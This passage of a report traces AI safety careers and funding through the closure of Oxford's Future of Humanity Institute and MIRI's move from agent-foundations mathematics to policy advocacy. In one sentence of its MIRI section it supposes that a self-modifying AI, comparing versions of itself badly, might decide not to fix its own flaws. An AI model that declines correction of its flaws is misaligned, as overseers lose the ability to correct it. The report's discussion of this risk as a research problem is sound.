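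In July 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth wrote that the field's main shortage had changed. For years grantmakers had told him that they lacked people and projects to fund, but in the past month or two "that situation has reversed". He was relying mostly on word of mouth. Lightspeed Grants, a new funder, had $5 million to spend and received about 600 applications, which gives his account some support. Many of those applications may have been weak, so the number alone does not show how many good projects went unfunded.

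FTX was not the only cause of the shortage. The field had grown about fifteenfold since the end of 2016, when it had roughly 20 full-time technical researchers, so more people needed paying. Funders also had clearer ideas about what to support. One estimate put major funders' spending on AI safety 30% lower in 2023 than in 2022, but according to the survey this was too pessimistic because it seemed to leave out some of what Open Philanthropy would spend.

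Open Philanthropy's main problem in AI safety was a lack of staff. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was its only grantmaker working mainly on technical AI safety, and the organisation could not assess every plausible AI proposal. An applicant could miss out on a grant because nobody had time to consider the application, even though the money was available.

### Funding in 2026

The shortage eased as Open Philanthropy expanded. Its chief executive, Berger (2024), wrote that in two years it had more than doubled its staff to about 110 and nearly doubled its annual giving to over $750 million across all causes. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* puts total funding for AI safety in 2024 at $111.2 million, including $9.9 million in grants that OpenAI had announced alongside its Superalignment work.

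Funding has grown substantially since then. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $400 million in public AI safety grants in 2025 and may give around $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025 and roughly three times as much in the first half of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million this year. The field as a whole is no longer short of money in the way Wentworth described.

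Small grants for individuals have not grown nearly as much. Coefficient Giving's public AI safety grants in 2025 averaged about $1.8 million, and it usually finds projects through its own research rather than applications, although it also runs the career programme described earlier. The Long-Term Future Fund now gives perhaps $3 million a year. Manifund, an online platform where regrantors can make their own funding decisions, made 234 grants in 2025, totalling only about $6 million. BlueDot Impact began making grants to individuals and new projects in 2026 and plans to give about $4 million this year.

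The field therefore has more money now than when the old guides described money as plentiful. But most of it goes to organisations, and a newcomer who wants $20,000 for six months of study still has to compete for a small part of the total.

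## An employer that closed: the Future of Humanity Institute

FHI took more than three years to close, whereas the FTX Future Fund collapsed within days. For most of those years, a newcomer had little chance of getting a job at FHI.

### From three researchers to forty staff

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI at Oxford in 2005 with an initial three-year grant from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned philanthropist. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that he was one of only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom at first, and that they sometimes took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. He admits that the report is neither complete nor unbiased.

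FHI's early work was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a main subject after 2010, and FHI hired two technical safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* then brought the institute much more attention and money. Its technical researchers studied, among other things, how to make AI systems that people can safely interrupt and how a system might learn what people value by observing their behaviour.

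According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI's researchers were among the first to run experiments on alignment as well as theorise about it. Jan Leike spent time there, and Owain Evans and two junior colleagues helped create a test of AI models' truthfulness that major developers still use. 80,000 Hours therefore had good reason to think of FHI as a place for technical research, although many of FHI's staff worked on philosophy, biological risks or policy.

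Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, had ever received. The EA Newsletter (October 2018) reported three new hires and plans to open three more posts in operations. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, and was running out of room for desks.

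Even then, jobs there were hard to get and keep. By Sandberg's account, university rules made it almost impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background. Contracts lasted two or three years, and only about 30% of those hired were offered an extension. He defends the short contracts because they let the institute take a chance on unproven people when Oxford could hardly dismiss anyone. A post at FHI gave a newcomer a few years of training and contacts, but no promise of a career there.

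### The hiring freeze

A hiring freeze kept FHI from recruiting freely after 2020. Ough dates the freeze to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. Sandberg attributes it to the Faculty of Philosophy, which he says also stopped the institute from raising money.

FHI had continued recruiting until about 2020. In *Writing about my job*, a philosopher who was still finishing a doctorate at New York University describes starting as a research fellow there on 1 October 2020. The philosopher was probably among the last people FHI hired through ordinary recruitment.

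Ough reports that the institute occasionally negotiated an exception to the freeze for a particular post. But staff who had to argue for each appointment presumably argued for someone whose work they already knew, so these exceptions were of little use to a stranger who had found FHI in a career guide.

The institute had money but could not hire freely, so the size of its grants was a poor guide to its prospects as an employer. A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires and later stopped them altogether. The restrictions also affected projects with outside support. Jan Kulveit, a researcher at the institute, led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 during the first wave and wanted to extend it to the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but the expansion never happened because the university would have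 found it too difficult to accept the grant, partly because Kulveit wanted to spend it on outside software engineers.

The institute shrank as people left, and by June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017. In 2022 it also lost the ability to update its website. The most recent description of its mission there, from 2020, called it a "unique world-leading research center". A reader who checked a guide's recommendation against the site would not have learned that the institute was in decline.

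In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a 1996 email containing a racist claim about intelligence and a racial slur. Oxford suspended him during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues. His colleagues asked the university what would happen to FHI, but Ough was told that it refused to speak to them because this was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

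Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, that it was closing and that he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, and a landing page with a four-paragraph statement replaced its website.

### The 80,000 Hours review

Todd named FHI twice in the older 80,000 Hours career review. He listed it near the beginning among the major centres where people could work on technical safety, along with DeepMind and OpenAI, and again among the ten recommended organisations at the end. The history of his text overlaps with the institute's decline as follows:

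| Date | At the institute | The career review |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | The hiring freeze begins | |
| 23 November 2021 | The freeze is about a year old | Todd posts the review on the Effective Altruism Forum |
| June 2022 or later | Staff numbers are back to their 2017 level | 80,000 Hours adds a link to Rogers-Smith's guide and keeps the entry for FHI |
| By 12 December 2023 | The faculty decides around this time not to renew contracts | 80,000 Hours has a new review |
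| 16 April 2024 | The institute closes | |

The date on the forum post does not show when Todd wrote each part of the text. The recommended organisations include Anthropic, which was founded in 2021, so someone worked on the list after the freeze began. The description of FHI may be older, copied from an earlier draft. But 80,000 Hours had at least two chances to reconsider it, when Todd posted the review and when the link to Rogers-Smith's guide was added.

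The replacement's date is also approximate. Hilton (2023) reads the new review aloud in *Career review*, a podcast episode from 12 December, so the review existed by then. It now appears at the 80,000 Hours web address that Todd's forum post links to, so readers who follow the link get the newer advice, while those who read only the forum copy still see FHI recommended. A Japanese translation on the forum, with the same 2021 date, also names the institute as a place to do this research.

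80,000 Hours had therefore replaced the review at least four months before FHI closed. While the old review was current, FHI was open, had money and employed well-known researchers, but newcomers had almost no chance of a job there. The recommendation had probably stopped being useful to them before Todd posted it. If he or a colleague had checked only whether FHI still existed, the recommendation would have passed until the spring of 2024.

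FHI's entry had no link to current vacancies, perhaps because somebody at 80,000 Hours knew that the institute was not recruiting. The omission may equally have been an oversight, and the text did not explain it. A short warning that the institute was not recruiting would have been enough. Todd mentions that several people whom 80,000 Hours had advised were working at the centres he named, so he could probably have found someone to ask.

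The review's advice on training made the problem worse. Todd recommended a machine learning doctorate as a first step, and thought that research posts at academic centres such as FHI would probably require one. A student who read the review in November 2021 and began a four-year doctorate the following autumn would have finished in 2026, two years after the institute closed. Todd mentions that Daniel Ziegler's doctorate might have taken six years. Readers at this stage needed to know whether FHI would be hiring several years later, and nobody could promise that it would.

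The doctorate would still have been useful, because it could also lead to AI policy or commercial work. By August 2023, though, Tyler Johnston doubted that it was the right first step. In a comment on Todd's post, he passed on a remark by Leike that people didn't need a doctorate to enter the field and might not have time for one, and he suggested that the review say more about other routes.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

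Sandberg blames the closure on a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI wanted to hire quickly, work with companies and employ people from many disciplines, while the faculty made decisions slowly under rigid rules. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

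He also admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics or getting on with the faculty, and that its staff several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take a message, with serious results. As the institute grew, it needed a more formal structure, and he thinks it "somewhat failed" to create one.

Other former staff were harsher. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that in his time FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences Ough heard about were small. Staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments. The institute once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges.

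Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up the institute's training programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter he praised Bostrom as an intellectual leader but said he delegated poorly and had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year.

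The university has said very little about the closure. It said in a public statement that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided to close FHI after doing so, and it acknowledged the institute's important contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of capacity to manage the institute. He asked whether the 1996 email had played any part, and the university said it had not.

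Oxford's reason is plausible. FHI had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers, so the faculty could reasonably object to running its payroll, recruitment and grants. The faculty and FHI also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, said the faculty cared about much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world".

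On the other hand, every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the freezes were meant to stifle the institute. They may be right, but they could only infer the faculty's motives, and the head of the faculty from 2018 declined to comment. The criticisms by Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cotton-Barratt are especially credible because both had helped to build FHI and wanted it to succeed. A badly matched host probably made the institute's work slow and difficult, and FHI's managers probably did too little to keep the host's support.

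Ough compares FHI with the Global Priorities Institute, a similar research centre in the same faculty that outlasted it. The institute was less eccentric, and its work looked more like ordinary academic research, which suggests that the faculty could tolerate such a centre if it behaved conventionally. However, the institute may itself have closed in 2025. William MacAskill, one of its founders, gives its dates as 2017 to 2025 on his website, though these may only be the years he worked there.

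To save FHI, its senior staff discussed appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research, moving it to one of Oxford's colleges or to the physics faculty, and leaving the university. None of this happened, partly because they valued their connection with Oxford. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. An earlier closure would also have been better for readers of career guides, because Todd would almost certainly not have recommended an institute that had closed a year before his review appeared.

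### What newcomers could apply for

FHI had offered people four main ways in, and the freeze did not affect them all equally.

- **Research posts.** FHI was openly recruiting in 2018, and the fellow from New York started in October 2020. After that there were only the negotiated exceptions. No single employer replaced these posts. Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to develop safe AI, Toby Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research.
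- **The Research Scholars Programme.** From 2018 this allowed promising young researchers to spend two years at the institute. FHI had found that many applicants for its jobs were interested only in narrow subjects, and it hoped to train people who could connect different fields. The freeze covered new scholars, so the last ordinary intake was in 2020 at the latest, and anyone who joined that autumn would have finished in 2022. Some later fellowships are open to people at the same stage, but the Governance of AI fellowships described below are shorter and cover a single subject.
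- **Doctoral scholarships.** Also from 2018, FHI paid for doctoral students at Oxford whose research fitted its interests, in subjects from law and computer science to zoology. When it made the last award is unclear. For the money alone, a student can now try Coefficient Giving's career development programme, but it does not provide a desk among FHI's researchers.
- **Summer fellowships.** Students, including undergraduates, could spend a summer at the institute. There were summer fellows in the years just before the pandemic, but the date of the last intake is uncertain. The Centre for the Governance of AI later offered a three-month summer fellowship of its own.

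The Research Scholars Programme was probably the greatest loss to newcomers, because it gave them two paid years to explore several fields before choosing one. Such positions are much rarer than doctoral scholarships or jobs for experienced researchers. The programme was also most useful to the people who relied on guides, since they often knew that they wanted to work on AI safety but not what they could contribute.

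### The Centre for the Governance of AI

FHI's AI governance programme left before the institute closed and continued as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Allan Dafoe had joined FHI in 2017 to set up the programme, which grew into the institute's largest team. GovAI dates its foundation to 2018 and traces its origins to this programme and an earlier research group at Yale. It became independent in June 2021, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*.

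Sandberg writes that the GovAI team left to escape the faculty's restrictions. GovAI said at the time that Dafoe had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind, and the university would not let him hold both posts. The centre's status at Oxford depended on his position there, so its staff decided to set up a nonprofit. They added that they had already considered this, partly because it would mean much less administration. Both explanations can be true, with Dafoe's new job forcing a decision and experience of the faculty making leaving more attractive.

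One commenter saw a severe conflict of interest in the plan for Dafoe to remain as co-leader. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the centre studied how states might regulate companies like it. A member of the team replied that people with a clear conflict would take no part in the relevant decisions, and that industry representatives would not form a majority on the board.

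When the centre relaunched, Ben Garfinkel was its acting director and Dafoe had become its president, an advisory role. The centre published rules on conflicts of interest and said that it did not currently accept money from private companies. The commenter welcomed this openness about funding but wanted a policy ruling out corporate money in future too.

The important change for newcomers was that the centre could recruit, while FHI, in the same building, was still under the hiring freeze. In its relaunch announcement, GovAI invited applications for research fellows, a chief of staff and a three-month summer fellowship. It planned to run its regular fellowships for junior researchers twice a year. It also had money to pay the people it recruited. According to the EA Forum entry, it had received more than $3.5 million in grants by July 2022, most of it from Open Philanthropy.

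GovAI was a good replacement for FHI in a guide to policy careers but a poor one in Todd's review, which was about technical research. Readers who had chosen FHI for its technical research would have done better to look at the other organisations Todd listed.

### What is still online

The landing page was still online in July 2026. It contains the Future of Humanity Institute's own short account of the freeze and closure, and lists seven books and dozens of papers, including eight on AI safety and nine on AI governance. It also links to the institute's technical reports, Ough's article and old versions of the institute's website in the Internet Archive.

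Oxford's online repository lists the final report under Future of Humanity Institute (2024), and the page was still available in June 2026. The recorded deposit date is 12 April 2024, four days before the closure. Sandberg's footnotes link to FHI pages that the Internet Archive saved on 7 April, including the announcement of the £13.3 million grant.

A guide that cited the institute for its research needs only a few new links, and a student can still read most of what Todd's readers might have read in 2021. But someone who wanted to work there has to look for a different employer.

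## An employer that changed its work: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Unlike FHI, which had closed, MIRI was open and hiring in 2025. But a student who had prepared for a job there with MIRI's own research guide would have trained for work that the institute had mostly given up. Among the main guides, this is the only one in which an employer told people how to come and work for it. MIRI struggled to keep the guide up to date even though it knew its own plans better than any outside author could.

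The institute had changed direction several times before Soares wrote the guide. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. He assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to making such AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in existential risk and good reasoning. Mathematical research became its main work only in 2013, a year or so before the guide. A student who began a long course of study for MIRI in 2014 was relying on this fourth strategy to last.

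### What the guide prepared people for

MIRI calls the research described in the guide "agent foundations". It aims to work out what it would mean for a machine to reason and choose well, before anyone builds one that is smarter than people. Soares wrote that the work looked much more like pure mathematics than like software engineering or practical machine learning. He put theory first because he thought it unwise to build a potentially superintelligent machine and learn only afterwards why it worked.

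In one of his examples, a small computer program represents an entire universe. Part of it is a shorter program, the agent, which picks one of three actions that lead to a low, medium and high score, respectively. The agent's goal is the high score, but its model of the universe wrongly shows the second action leading there, so it picks that action and gets the medium score.

It seems obvious that the agent should have picked the third action. To show this, you would work out what would have happened if it had. But the agent is a fixed program that picks the second action every time it runs, and it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it picked another. In such a tiny universe, you can look up each action's score in a list. In a realistic one, where other agents may be predicting this agent's choice, you would also have to decide what else changes along with that choice. Soares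 wrote that nobody had a satisfactory theory of this, even with full knowledge of the universe and unlimited computing power.

The problem matters for safety because an AI that can rewrite its own code has to compare what would happen under different versions of itself. If it compares them badly, it may decide not to fix some of its flaws.

Before contributing to this research, a student had to learn some set theory, logic, probability and theory of computation, and then study one of MIRI's topics in depth. For decision theory, this included provability logic, which MIRI's researchers used to study agents that decide whether to cooperate based on what they can prove about each other's behaviour.

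### A guide that fell behind

MIRI kept its 2014 promise of regular updates to the guide only briefly. In 2016 it adopted a second research agenda, on machine learning. That September, MIRI inserted a note saying that the guide did not cover the new agenda, and referred readers to another document. Less than two years after publication, the guide described only part of MIRI's research.

MIRI made few other changes to the guide after mid-2015. It replaced two textbooks, added a few works, mostly on statistics and machine learning, and removed an anthology on global catastrophes. A staff member listed these changes on an online forum, apparently after a reader asked whether one reference was out of date. They concluded that the guide lacked a lot of new material, and put a notice at the top.

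In the notice, dated March 2019, MIRI admitted that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. It now advised programmers to apply to its workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs at MIRI. Applicants needed no prior knowledge of its research, so the reading list had become optional for the people MIRI most wanted to hire. MIRI advised readers who wanted to learn the mathematics to start with a newer introduction, *Embedded Agency*, and a set of exercises on fixed point theorems, which are important in this kind of research. It also suggested discussing the subject on LessWrong or starting a local MIRIx group.

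The advice on mathematics is still useful, because a student can do the exercises whatever happens to MIRI, but the advice on engineering jobs was out of date in less than two years.

### The engineering programme

MIRI began a new research programme in 2017. Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* that it involved building software to test the researchers' ideas. Its most ambitious aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method by which most modern AI systems learn. Gradient descent gradually adjusts a system's internal numbers to reduce its errors, and it works even if nobody understands the result. Soares thought that a very powerful system built this way would be too opaque to align. He wanted an equally widely applicable method that produced systems people could understand from the start.

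The programme and agent foundations had the same purpose, which Soares called "deconfusion". By this he meant making it possible to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense by accident. He admitted that most outsiders would probably see the work as of academic interest at best.

For newcomers, the important change was that MIRI now believed it could also use excellent engineers from many backgrounds. Until then, it had only known how to speed up its research with a rare kind of mathematician. It was looking for people as capable as a very good programmer at Google, but it didn't require a doctorate, research experience or any background in machine learning, which was less formal preparation than most employers in the field asked for.

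MIRI also offered several ways to get to know it:

- **Conversation.** Anyone interested could talk to Buck Shlegeris, a MIRI computer scientist who helped with recruitment.
- **Retraining.** MIRI gave some programmers grants to study machine learning for three months, so that they could move into AI safety.
- **Workshops.** AI Risk for Computer Scientists was a workshop of four and a half days, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It was open only to people who Shlegeris thought were probably good enough for MIRI to hire.
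- **Summer places.** MIRI took 30 summer fellows and six interns in 2018. It recommended these places to mathematicians rather than engineers.

Applicants had to take the value of the research largely on trust, however, because MIRI had decided to keep most of its results private. It feared that an insight into how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Its researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to attract and assess new researchers.

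MIRI had few jobs to offer even at the height of the programme. It aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019. By May 2019 it had added three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known developer in Haskell, the programming language MIRI used for much of its code. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), it then expected to reach six to eight by the end of the year. The notice on the research guide, by then two months old, probably led many more people to consider the job than MIRI could hire.

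### The research push that failed

In November 2018, Soares wrote of the new research that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

Soares did not know why the research had failed. MIRI might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. MIRI gave it up partly because progress was slow. Soares thought researchers had to solve alignment before somebody built an AI system with general human-level abilities, so he saw slow progress as a reason to look for something better. He was no more hopeful about other organisations' research.

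Some of the programme's staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the programme, and others moved to different experiments. MIRI had no new strategy. It was considering whether to house a range of projects, commit to an entirely new approach or carry parts of the old theory forward, and it was also thinking of leaving Berkeley.

MIRI's engineers lost their project because its leaders changed their minds about what was worth doing. The money had not run out, as it had for the Future Fund's grantees. MIRI had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy that year and spent more than $7.4 million in total. Nor had a host institution stopped it from hiring, as happened to FHI. An outsider could hardly have seen the change coming, because the results that led to it were private.

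A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity around the end of 2025, described "the research push of 2020/2021" as the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The project was ambitious, involved many people and rested on a speculative idea that might have been amazing. The dates don't quite fit the programme that Soares had given up on by December 2020, so the employee may have meant its last phase, the attempts to rescue it or a separate project. The employee also thought the agent foundations team had been a clear success, because its ideas had become basic to discussions of how AI agents behave. Outsiders can check the judgement about agent foundations against published papers, but secrecy makes the one about the research push almost impossible to assess.

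One MIRI researcher doubted that the secrecy had helped. In *Leaving MIRI seeking funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that it had left him feeling somewhat burned out, and that he had never been clear what would happen if MIRI did come up with something good enough. MIRI had introduced the policy partly to move faster, but he thought private research moved significantly more slowly because it got less feedback.

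### The June 2022 notice

MIRI did not correct its advice to engineers for another 18 months. Throughout 2021, a programmer reading the research guide would apparently still have read that the best thing to do was apply for a job at MIRI. The 2020 strategy post was on the same website, but a newcomer had no reason to look for it.

In June 2022 MIRI added a second notice above the first, announcing that it was doing "less hiring (though not zero hiring)" and was not running its workshops, though it might run more in future. That month Rogers-Smith wrote in his guide that he was unsure whether MIRI was recruiting.

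Around the same time, a staff member posted a forum comment that would have been more useful to an ordinary graduate or programmer than the notice, because it explained who could still get a job. MIRI was looking for people who could produce promising new ideas about alignment, and for executives who could run large projects with little supervision. Both were rare, and the staff member advised most other people to consider Redwood Research, which was much keener to hire engineers.

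The notice sent programmers with questions to Shlegeris, MIRI's former recruiter, who had moved to Redwood Research. The e-mail link in MIRI's 2019 notice, three years earlier, had also led to him, judging by a copy of the guide in Longterm Wiki's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence*. The referral was friendly, as MIRI had helped set up an office that Redwood shared with other groups, and it often encouraged engineers to apply there. But the advice was useful only while Shlegeris had time to answer strangers and Redwood had jobs for them.

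MIRI also recommended a general field guide, a text on how to become an independent alignment researcher, and a collection of conversations about its own views. These were sensible choices because readers could use them without working at MIRI. But independent researchers need an income, which became harder to find when the Future Fund collapsed five months later.

The last notice, from June 2022, came before MIRI turned to policy and began hiring again. Further down, the guide still describes the two old routes into a research job, MIRI's workshops and its research forum, though an added note explains that other forums had replaced that one by 2019. A reader who relied on the guide today would think that MIRI was a mathematics institute with few vacancies, when it is now an advocacy and policy organisation with several.

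### Why MIRI put policy ahead of research

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 and explained the change in January 2024. In its first newsletter since July 2022, Harlan Stewart, a new member of the communications team, wrote that MIRI would continue to support some technical research, but that its new top priority was "broad public communication and policy change".

MIRI's argument for changing its work began with its belief that little time was left. In the autumn of 2023 it asked most of its researchers how soon they expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one researcher's answer of 52.

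MIRI also thought alignment research would probably not succeed in that time. It believed that researchers, at MIRI and elsewhere, had made very little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was either working on questions that did not address the central difficulty or making assumptions that removed it. If that was right, somebody would have to delay smarter-than-human AI to give researchers more time.

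MIRI had known for years that delaying AI development would help. But it had put more hope in a technical solution, even though research was going slowly, because an international agreement to stop development seemed very hard to reach and enforce. It changed this judgement in 2023 for two reasons. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, which made them even more pessimistic about how much time was left. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected.

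It gave several examples. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and for a week it was the most viewed page on the magazine's website. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate, where Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

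MIRI concluded that policy work was now more likely to succeed than research, though it still thought success very unlikely. Its main objective was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. If governments would not agree to that yet, MIRI wanted them to at least prepare an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or halt the whole field later. Communications would support the policy work, and technical research became the lowest priority.

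Showing that governments are unlikely to halt AI would not refute the argument unless alignment research looked more promising than policy work. Many researchers think it does, and for them the argument fails at its second step. The evidence about politics was also weaker than the evidence about AI. A popular article and a serious discussion in the Senate showed that people were paying attention, but not that they would agree to halt AI. In October 2026 Soares was still calling on governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity*.

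MIRI's published strategy included one staff member's dissent from the new priorities. This person argued that MIRI was best at research and should hire more people to do experiments. They expected persuading AI companies and scientists to achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years, and thought MIRI could help by producing strong technical arguments and working out how regulators should measure whether a system is safe.

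### The agent foundations researchers leave

The new strategy left little room for the people who did the work described in the research guide. MIRI (2024) announced in June that its agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and championed the team, but they had become increasingly doubtful that such research could produce significant results in time.

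MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would use MIRI's charitable status and raise its own money, an arrangement MIRI already had with the research group AI Impacts. They decided it made most sense to part ways, but their announcement did not explain why they rejected the alternatives.

A commenter on *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found this puzzling. The commenter could see that the team no longer fitted an organisation that campaigned for a pause. But the point of a pause is to use the extra time, and MIRI still believed that somebody had to solve these problems eventually. Hosting the team would have cost relatively little if other donors had paid its salaries. The decision is easier to understand if managing the team would have taken up the leaders' time, or if they thought the researchers would do as well on their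 own, but MIRI gave neither reason.

Abram Demski, one of the team, said he had spent much of the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the decision, and then on applying for grants and jobs. By August he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not found funding. He set up a page where readers could support him with monthly payments, though he did not expect it to become his main income. Someone soon signed up for the $500 option, and commenters urged him to add more expensive ones.

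Demski chose to continue with agent foundations. People inside and outside MIRI had told him this was better than switching. His main question was when an AI that can modify itself, or build a successor, will preserve the properties that make it safe. He described the central difficulty as one of trust, because an AI cannot predict in detail what its successor will do if the successor is more intelligent.

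He was an established researcher whose work many LessWrong readers knew, but he still had trouble finding a salary for this research. A student who had just finished the guide's reading would have found it even harder. The one employer that had reliably paid people to do this mathematics no longer wanted a team for it, although the mathematics had not gone out of date.

In late 2025, MIRI was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research by its own staff. A copy of its staff page from spring 2026, on Longterm Wiki, lists Sam Eisenstat under research, alongside colleagues in governance and communications.

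### Technical governance

In early 2024 MIRI set up a technical governance team to study the parts of AI policy that depend on knowing how AI systems and computer chips work. The team started with two people, Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett, and planned to grow to between five and eight by the end of the year. Its first tasks included finding weaknesses in AI companies' safety policies, replying to government consultations and suggesting better safety standards.

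The team has since turned to more specific questions, such as whether governments could tell if somebody was secretly training a powerful AI model. Monitoring the specialised chips that such training requires might make this possible, so the team has studied how to check what chips are doing and how to stop their owners from tampering with the checks. In 2025 it helped write a draft international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and it now wants to turn such plans into detailed proposals that politicians could use.

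This work is the closest at MIRI to the jobs that the research guide described. It is still research, and a background in computer science helps. But it produces policy proposals, and the years of logic and set theory that MIRI once asked for are of little use in it.

### Whether a research institute can do policy work

Most commenters welcomed the new strategy, but several doubted that MIRI was the right organisation to carry it out. One supporter pointed out that MIRI had probably recruited its staff for technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment, while policy and outreach might require quite different skills. Another commenter asked how confident MIRI was that a research organisation could influence policy at all. A third expected the change to be harmful overall, because MIRI would gain little political influence while discouraging people from doing technical research.

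In practice, MIRI responded by hiring different people. Gretta Duleba came to manage communications, Thiergart to manage research, and Stewart to run the newsletter. The agent foundations researchers left instead of becoming lobbyists. This answers the first doubt quite well, though it also confirms that the people MIRI had recruited for mathematics were not the ones it now needed. As a US charity, MIRI can legally do only limited lobbying, so it works with organisations that have more freedom to campaign.

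Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* became a New York Times bestseller in 2025. MIRI reports that members of the US Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, and in late 2025 Bourgon was invited to testify to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. These results suggest that MIRI can get politicians' attention, but they do not yet show that it can change a law. MIRI itself said it did not yet know how much of this interest would lead to action.

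When MIRI asked for donations that winter, a critic argued that Yudkowsky did not understand modern AI well enough to advise governments about it, and that MIRI's leaders responded badly to criticism. Responding badly to criticism would do more damage in public advocacy than in research. A MIRI employee replied that respected experts who disagreed with Yudkowsky on many points still thought him worth listening to, and that MIRI's warning depended far more on how powerful AI systems would be than on how they worked. Even if that is right about the warning, a government adviser on chip monitoring or safety standards needs to know how current systems work. MIRI's case for itself as a policy organisation therefore rests more on its technical governance team than on its founders.

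The third commenter's fear is the most relevant to readers of career guides. MIRI helped persuade many people to take up alignment research, and when it announced that such research would probably fail, some of them may have given up. Neither the Future Fund nor FHI had told newcomers that the work was unlikely to succeed. It is hard to know how many people MIRI discouraged. MIRI's own argument gave technical researchers some reason to continue, since a pause would be useful only if people used it to solve the problem.

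### Who can still get a job at MIRI

MIRI has been recruiting on and off since 2024, and vacancies do not stay open for long. In April 2024, MIRI's *Career Opportunities* page listed two kinds of job, for researchers and writers in technical governance. Both were closed while staff assessed applications.

The book's success led MIRI to recruit on a larger scale. Around December 2025, it said it hoped to hire two to eight people for its communications team within three months. The team then had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky. MIRI wanted to try many ways of spreading its ideas, from newsletters to collaborations with online video creators, and to measure which explanations worked.

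Its main openings since then were as follows:

| Opening | Work | Pay and place |
|---|---|---|
| Communications posts, from December 2025 | Writing, editing, social media, contact with journalists, analysis of what persuades people | Mostly $80,000–160,000 a year; remote or in Berkeley |
| Technical governance fellowship, early 2026 | A research project on AI governance with guidance from the team | $1,200 a week for eight weeks; mostly remote |
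| Technical governance researcher, advertised in June 2026 | Research and writing on AI policy | $120,000–200,000 a year; Berkeley |

The details of the fellowship come from *MIRI Technical Governance Research Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website. It gives a deadline of 1 July 2026 for a fellowship in early 2026, so the dates are worth checking with MIRI. The job site Built In classes the research post as entry level in its listing, *Technical Governance Researcher*.

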